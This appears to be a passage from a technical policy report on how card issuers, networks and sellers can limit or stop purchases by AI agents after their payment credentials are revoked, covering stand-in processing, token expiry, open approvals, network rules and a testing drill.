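A daily limit restricts how fast an agent spends but not how much it can have in open approvals. An agent with a limit of $100 a day could have $3,000 in open approvals after a month if its sellers used 30-day preauthorizations. An issuer could also cap the total it has approved but not yet paid, which it already tracks in order to hold the money for the purchases.

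A prepaid account has much the same effect. Each approval reduces the available balance, so open orders and new purchases together can't exceed the money loaded, as long as the issuer makes the decisions. Mastercard's general rulebook (2026) allows automatic top-ups from a payment card only on terms the cardholder agreed to in advance. If the balance is still too low after a top-up, the issuer must decline the purchase or approve only part of it. An owner who wants a firm ceiling would leave automatic top-ups off. Stand-in processing may still approve more than the account holds, because the network may not know the balance.

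Limits cause false declines every day, while most other remedies cause them only after a revocation or during an outage. If an agent legitimately places 20 orders of $25 each day, a daily limit of $300 blocks eight of them. The owner can approve larger amounts when needed, but an agent that asks for permission eight times a day saves its owner less work.

### A separate number range for agents

Issuers and networks apply many settings to whole ranges of card numbers. If agents' credentials had their own range, a bank could give them stricter settings or block them all without affecting its other customers. Mastercard already requires dedicated number ranges and product codes for prepaid cards.

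A card number range reserved for agents closes no gap by itself. It also lets sellers identify agents by the opening digits, so a web shop that doesn't want automated buyers could refuse them. Mastercard's rules forbid merchants from systematically declining remote purchases from particular cards, but enforcing that against thousands of small shops would be difficult.

A marker in the authorization request could serve some of the same purposes as a special card number. SoFi Tech Solutions reports that since April 2026 issuers have been able to recognize Mastercard's Agent Pay purchases during authorization and identify the agent or wallet involved. Issuers can use the marker in their own decisions, but someone would have to confirm that stand-in processing can use it too. If an agent enters its owner's ordinary card number, the request carries neither the marker nor a special number.

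### Sending every revocation to the network

The cheapest way to narrow the stand-in gap is for the issuer's system to notify the network automatically whenever a card's status changes. The issuer should wait for the network to acknowledge the update before telling the customer that the card is blocked everywhere. If no acknowledgement arrives, the system should try again and then alert staff.

The update has to cover cancellations, freezes, linked tokens and any earlier instruction to approve. Public rules don't seem to prevent this, but a deadline of, say, one minute would need a rule change. Visa could enforce the deadline by comparing the time of the issuer's block with the time of the entry.

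Issuers can also make the opposite mistake and leave an entry in place after a freeze ends. A forgotten entry in the exception file blocks a good card only when the network answers for the issuer, so the customer may never notice. A forgotten token suspension is worse because it blocks every purchase made with that token. Issuers therefore need the same acknowledgement when they lift a suspension.

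Deleting a token from a phone may not have the same effect as asking the issuer to suspend it. According to Marqeta, Mastercard planned an October 2026 change to how it processes purchases on tokens that consumers have deleted from their phone wallets, including merchant-initiated charges. In its summary, Marqeta describes the change as simpler processing but doesn't specify whether such purchases go through. An owner who wants to stop an agent should ask the issuer to suspend the token and get confirmation that it has.

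### Declining agents in stand-in processing

An issuer could go further and have the network refuse all its agents' purchases whenever the issuer can't answer. For Mastercard cards, the obstacle is that stand-in limits must be at or above Mastercard's default amounts, so an issuer can't set a limit of zero where the default is positive. Issuers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Gibraltar have some choice of stand-in provider, but Mastercard requires them to respect the same minimums whichever provider they use.

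Mastercard could permit this without changing the rule's text, because it sets the default stand-in limit for each card program and could create a program for agents with a default of zero. An issuer acting alone could instead use tokens that expire unless its host renews them. Its stand-in limits would stay the same, but in a long outage the tokens would eventually expire and the network could no longer approve payments made with them. Mastercard might object that this defeats the purpose of the rule, so an issuer should ask Mastercard before relying on it.

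An explicit amendment would be clearer. It could read: "An Issuer may require the Stand-In Processing Service to decline all requests made with credentials that the Issuer has designated for automated agents. The default limits do not apply to those credentials, and such declines do not count towards the Issuer's failure rate."

The last clause matters most in Europe, where Mastercard counts failures across all transactions and treats an issuer as substandard if more than 1 percent fail in two months out of six. The effect would usually be small. If an issuer is down for 1 percent of the month and agents make a tenth of the purchases on its cards, declining the agents' purchases during the outage adds about 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate.

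Refusing all purchases during an outage mostly blocks good agents. If 10,000 agents each make five purchases an hour, averaging $25, a blanket refusal during a two-hour outage stops 100,000 purchases worth $2.5 million. If the owners of ten of those agents have revoked them but the revocations haven't reached the network, the refusal prevents 100 bad purchases worth $2,500. Most of the good agents can try again later, but if 2 percent of their purchases can't wait, sellers lose about $50,000 in sales.

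These figures are invented, but the imbalance will be similar whenever revocations are rare. Prompt updates to the network would stop the same ten agents while barely affecting the others. A blanket refusal therefore makes sense mainly for agents that could do far more harm than their purchases are worth, or for owners who choose it knowing that their agents will stop during an outage.

### Cancelling what the issuer has already approved

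Visa's rules prevent anyone, including the issuer, from unilaterally revoking an authorized payment before settlement, according to its disclosure to the Bank of Canada (Visa, 2025). This protects merchants and acquirers, who can rely on the payment even if the issuer becomes insolvent.

For now, the owner or issuer has to ask each seller to cancel. If the seller agrees, it stops the delivery and sends a reversal. Mastercard generally gives the seller 24 hours from the cancellation to send the reversal. The issuer must then release the held money within 60 minutes of matching the reversal to the original request.

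The issuer can help by supplying a list of open approvals that doesn't depend on the agent. Mastercard has been making it easier to match approvals to charges, which such a list requires. Since October 2025, its messages have carried an identifier that links the approval, any reversal and the final charge. According to Marqeta, issuers in the United States and Canada also had to be ready by October 2026 to receive more data for this matching.

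A rule change could replace the telephone calls with a standard message. The issuer would notify the seller of the revocation, and the seller would reply that it could cancel the order, had already delivered it, or could no longer stop the shipment. The seller would keep its payment for anything delivered and any cancellation fee the customer had agreed to. Otherwise, a traveller could avoid paying for a non-refundable hotel room by freezing a card.

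Faster clearing would not solve this problem. The Paypers' *Strategic talks* (2026), a report on an interview with Mastercard, describes a plan to clear purchases instantly, in parallel with authorization. That would nearly eliminate the time in which a revoked card can still be charged for a purchase approved earlier. But the seller could still ship the goods, and the cardholder would need a refund instead of a cancelled approval.

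Services that bill after use can narrow the gap more simply by billing more often. If an agent uses $50 of computing a day, a provider that charges the card at the end of a 28-day period could supply $1,400 of computing before it requests authorization. A provider that charges whenever the bill reaches $50 would discover a revocation within about a day, but would pay for 28 authorizations instead of one. Frequent billing therefore suits expensive services better than those that cost a few cents a day.

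### Checking the card again before delivery

A seller that ships days after an approval can send an account status inquiry before shipping. Mastercard doesn't require acquirers to support these inquiries, so some sellers may need to change acquirers or find another method.

The seller should send the inquiry with the credential the agent used, because an inquiry about the main card will show an open account if the issuer suspended only the agent's token. Even an inquiry about the token can't show that the owner has withdrawn permission for one order while leaving the token active.

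Sellers that hold their own tokens may not need to ask about a token's status. Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants*, a guide for sellers that replace stored card numbers with tokens, requires the seller to handle status changes started by the consumer or issuer. The seller's software could hold undelivered orders when it receives notice of such a change. But if the agent's company obtained the token, the notice may go to that company instead of the seller.

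Checking a card again can block orders that ordinary customers still want. For example, someone who mislays a card and freezes it for the weekend may still want a parcel due on Saturday. The seller can reduce this harm by holding the order and contacting the customer before cancelling it.

### Turning an approval into a decline within 72 hours

Mastercard's rule 2.11.3 also lets a merchant or acquirer turn an approved remote purchase into a decline if it believes in good faith that the purchase is fraudulent. Within 72 hours of the original authorization request, the merchant or acquirer must send a reversal for the full amount, tell the cardholder that it can't complete the purchase, and provide a phone number or email address. It doesn't have to explain its reasons.

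Whether a revoked agent's purchase qualifies depends on the reason for the revocation:

| What happened | Does rule 2.11.3 seem to apply? |
|---|---|
| Someone stole the credential or took control of the agent | Yes, if the seller has grounds to believe it |
| The agent bought something outside its instructions | Unclear |
| The agent bought computing time as instructed, and the owner later found it sending fraudulent messages | Probably not, because the payment was genuine |
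| The owner approved the order and then had second thoughts | No |

The second row is the hardest. Mastercard's general rulebook forbids merchants to submit purchases they know to be "fraudulent or not authorized by the Cardholder". Since that rule lists the two separately, a purchase can apparently lack authorization without being fraudulent, and rule 2.11.3 mentions only fraud. But a seller that learns the agent had no authority may still be unable to submit the charge, and would then need the customer's agreement to an ordinary cancellation.

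A revocation alone is weak evidence of fraud, because an issuer may close an account over unpaid bills. A seller that converted every approval on a revoked credential to a decline would also come close to the systematic declines that the rule prohibits. Many orders take longer than the rule's 72 hours to fulfill. If an order is approved on day 0 and the owner revokes the token on day 5, the seller can't use the rule to stop a parcel due on day 10.

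Mastercard could fix both problems with a modest change, letting the seller convert an approval at any time before delivery if the issuer reports that the credential has been revoked for any reason. Sellers could still deliver, so the change would help only those that already wanted to stop.

### Blocking a whole number range

In Europe, the April 2024 edition of the Visa rules allows Visa to require the companies that process its transactions to block any range of card numbers "at any time and without warning". The block can apply to authorizations, the creation of clearing records, settlement of amounts owed to the range, or any combination of these.

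Blocking a card range is unusual because it can affect purchases that the issuer approved before the block. If nobody can create a clearing record for an order approved last week, the charge can't reach the issuer, even though the seller may already have shipped the goods. A disconnected terminal wouldn't receive the block and could keep approving cards in the range, so the shop might find out only when it couldn't submit its charges.

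Visa may use the power to keep its system stable, to limit losses for itself and its members, or to prevent acts it thinks may be illegal. The provision looks designed mainly for a failing or misbehaving bank, and a permanent block leads Visa to take steps to end that bank's membership. But the wording is broad enough to cover a large group of agents committing crimes. Visa may also make exceptions, which could in principle allow purchases of food or medicine to continue.

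The disruption from blocking a card range depends almost entirely on who else has cards in it. If 50 harmful agents use numbers from a range with 200,000 cards, the block affects about 4,000 other cards for every agent it stops. If the bank had put its 5,000 agents in their own range, the block would affect 99 other agents for each harmful one, and no ordinary cardholders. Even then, a range block is useful only for the hours before the bank identifies the 50 harmful agents' tokens and can suspend those alone.

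Mastercard's power to decline a range in stand-in is narrower. It depends on detecting fraud, and the rule mentions such declines only as an example of what Mastercard may do. Neither network's published rules give a cardholder or a public authority the right to demand a block, so a government that wanted one would have to persuade the network or use its own legal powers.

### Who has a reason to act

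With offline chip approval and deferred authorization, the party that chooses the risk usually bears the loss, so it already has a reason to be careful.

When a charge clears late, the seller is best placed to stop the parcel, but the issuer pays if the charge arrives on time. Suppose a seller ships 1,000 parcels a day, worth $100 each, several days after approval. If one in a thousand buyers has revoked the credential by then, a status inquiry before each shipment would find one such parcel a day. At 2 cents an inquiry, the seller would spend $20 a day to cancel a sale that would have brought it $100.

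A rule could make the seller bear the loss if it ships more than, say, 24 hours after a notice of revocation. That would give sellers a reason to make the inquiries. But small sellers might not have software that can act on the notices, and some would refuse agents or raise their prices. A fairer rule would cover only sellers that can receive notices automatically and offer lower fees to those that agree to do so.

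The issuer bears the loss in stand-in processing, although Mastercard sets the minimum limits. The network could share the loss when it approved a purchase despite having an up-to-date revocation on file. An issuer that never sent the revocation would still bear the full loss.

None of these arrangements accounts for harm to outsiders. The agent's company may be able to stop the agent faster than the payment companies can, but card liability falls mainly on banks and merchants. An issuer can contractually require the company to stop the agent when a token's status changes. If the possible harm is large, a legal duty with a deadline would probably work better than another fee on the payment.

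### A worked design for one agent token

A small firm has an agent that normally spends $200 a day on software, computing and office supplies. Its issuer combines several of the remedies:

- The agent gets its own token, which works only for remote purchases.
- The token lasts two hours, and the issuer's host renews it every hour while the firm's permission stands.
- The network enforces limits of $100 a purchase and $300 a day.
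- The issuer caps open approvals at $500 and keeps a list of them for the firm.
- Two computing providers charge the token whenever the unpaid bill reaches $50.

The firm revokes the token at 10:00, just after a renewal and with nothing yet spent that day. At 10:10 the issuer loses its connection to the network for three hours. The table shows the most the agent can still spend if the suspension reached the network before the outage, and if it never arrived.

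| Path | Suspension reached the network | Suspension never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in processing | $0 | $300, ending at noon |
| Floor limit | $0 | $0 |
| Offline chip approval | $0 | $0 |
| Deferred authorization | $100 | $100 |
| Late clearing of open orders | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $600 | $900 |

The zero for floor limits assumes that no online seller has a floor limit above zero. The second column also assumes that the network enforces the token's limits and expiry during stand-in, which Mastercard's public documents don't confirm. If the network doesn't enforce them, the account's own stand-in limit applies.

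Open orders are the largest item in both columns, so the firm's first task after revoking the token is to call the sellers on the issuer's list. If the sellers cancel $350 of orders, the totals fall to $250 and $550. A lower cap on open approvals would reduce the totals further but would also stop the agent from ordering anything that ships slowly.

The design restricts agents in good standing somewhat on ordinary days and more during outages. An employee has to approve any order over $100, and the agent can't book most hotels. Another firm's agent whose token was also renewed at 10:00 would stop buying at noon and wait 70 minutes for the issuer to reconnect. The firm could choose a longer token life, but a token whose revocation was forgotten or unrecorded would then take longer to expire.

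### A drill to measure the last acceptance

An issuer can test how well such a design works by revoking a test credential and recording when a seller last accepts it. The issuer needs a token reserved for the test and the cooperation of the network and a few sellers. Mastercard forbids authorization requests for small amounts that don't represent an actual purchase, so the test should use real purchases of cheap items.

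Timing starts when the owner presses the button to revoke the token, not when the issuer's database changes. The sellers then submit a new purchase every 30 seconds. They should continue after the first refusal, because the issuer may decline a purchase at 10:05 and stand-in processing may approve a later one after the connection fails at 10:10. The result for new purchases is the time from the owner's action to the last acceptance, accurate to within 30 seconds.

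The issuer should run the drill once in ordinary conditions, once with its connection switched off shortly after the revocation, and once with the message to the network held back. The last run tests whether the limits and expiry work when the suspension fails. In every run, the issuer should also make the same purchases with a second, unrevoked token to count how many legitimate purchases each remedy refuses.

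One successful run proves little. Even if 30 independent runs all stop the token within a minute, up to about one revocation in ten could still take longer (at 95 percent confidence). The issuer should keep repeating the drill, especially after software changes.

Each run should also include a few orders that the issuer approves before the revocation and that the sellers plan to ship later. The issuer should record when it asks each seller to cancel, whether the seller does so, and when any remaining goods arrive. Tracking these orders may take 30 days or more, because the last goods bought with a revoked token may come from an order that nobody remembered to cancel.
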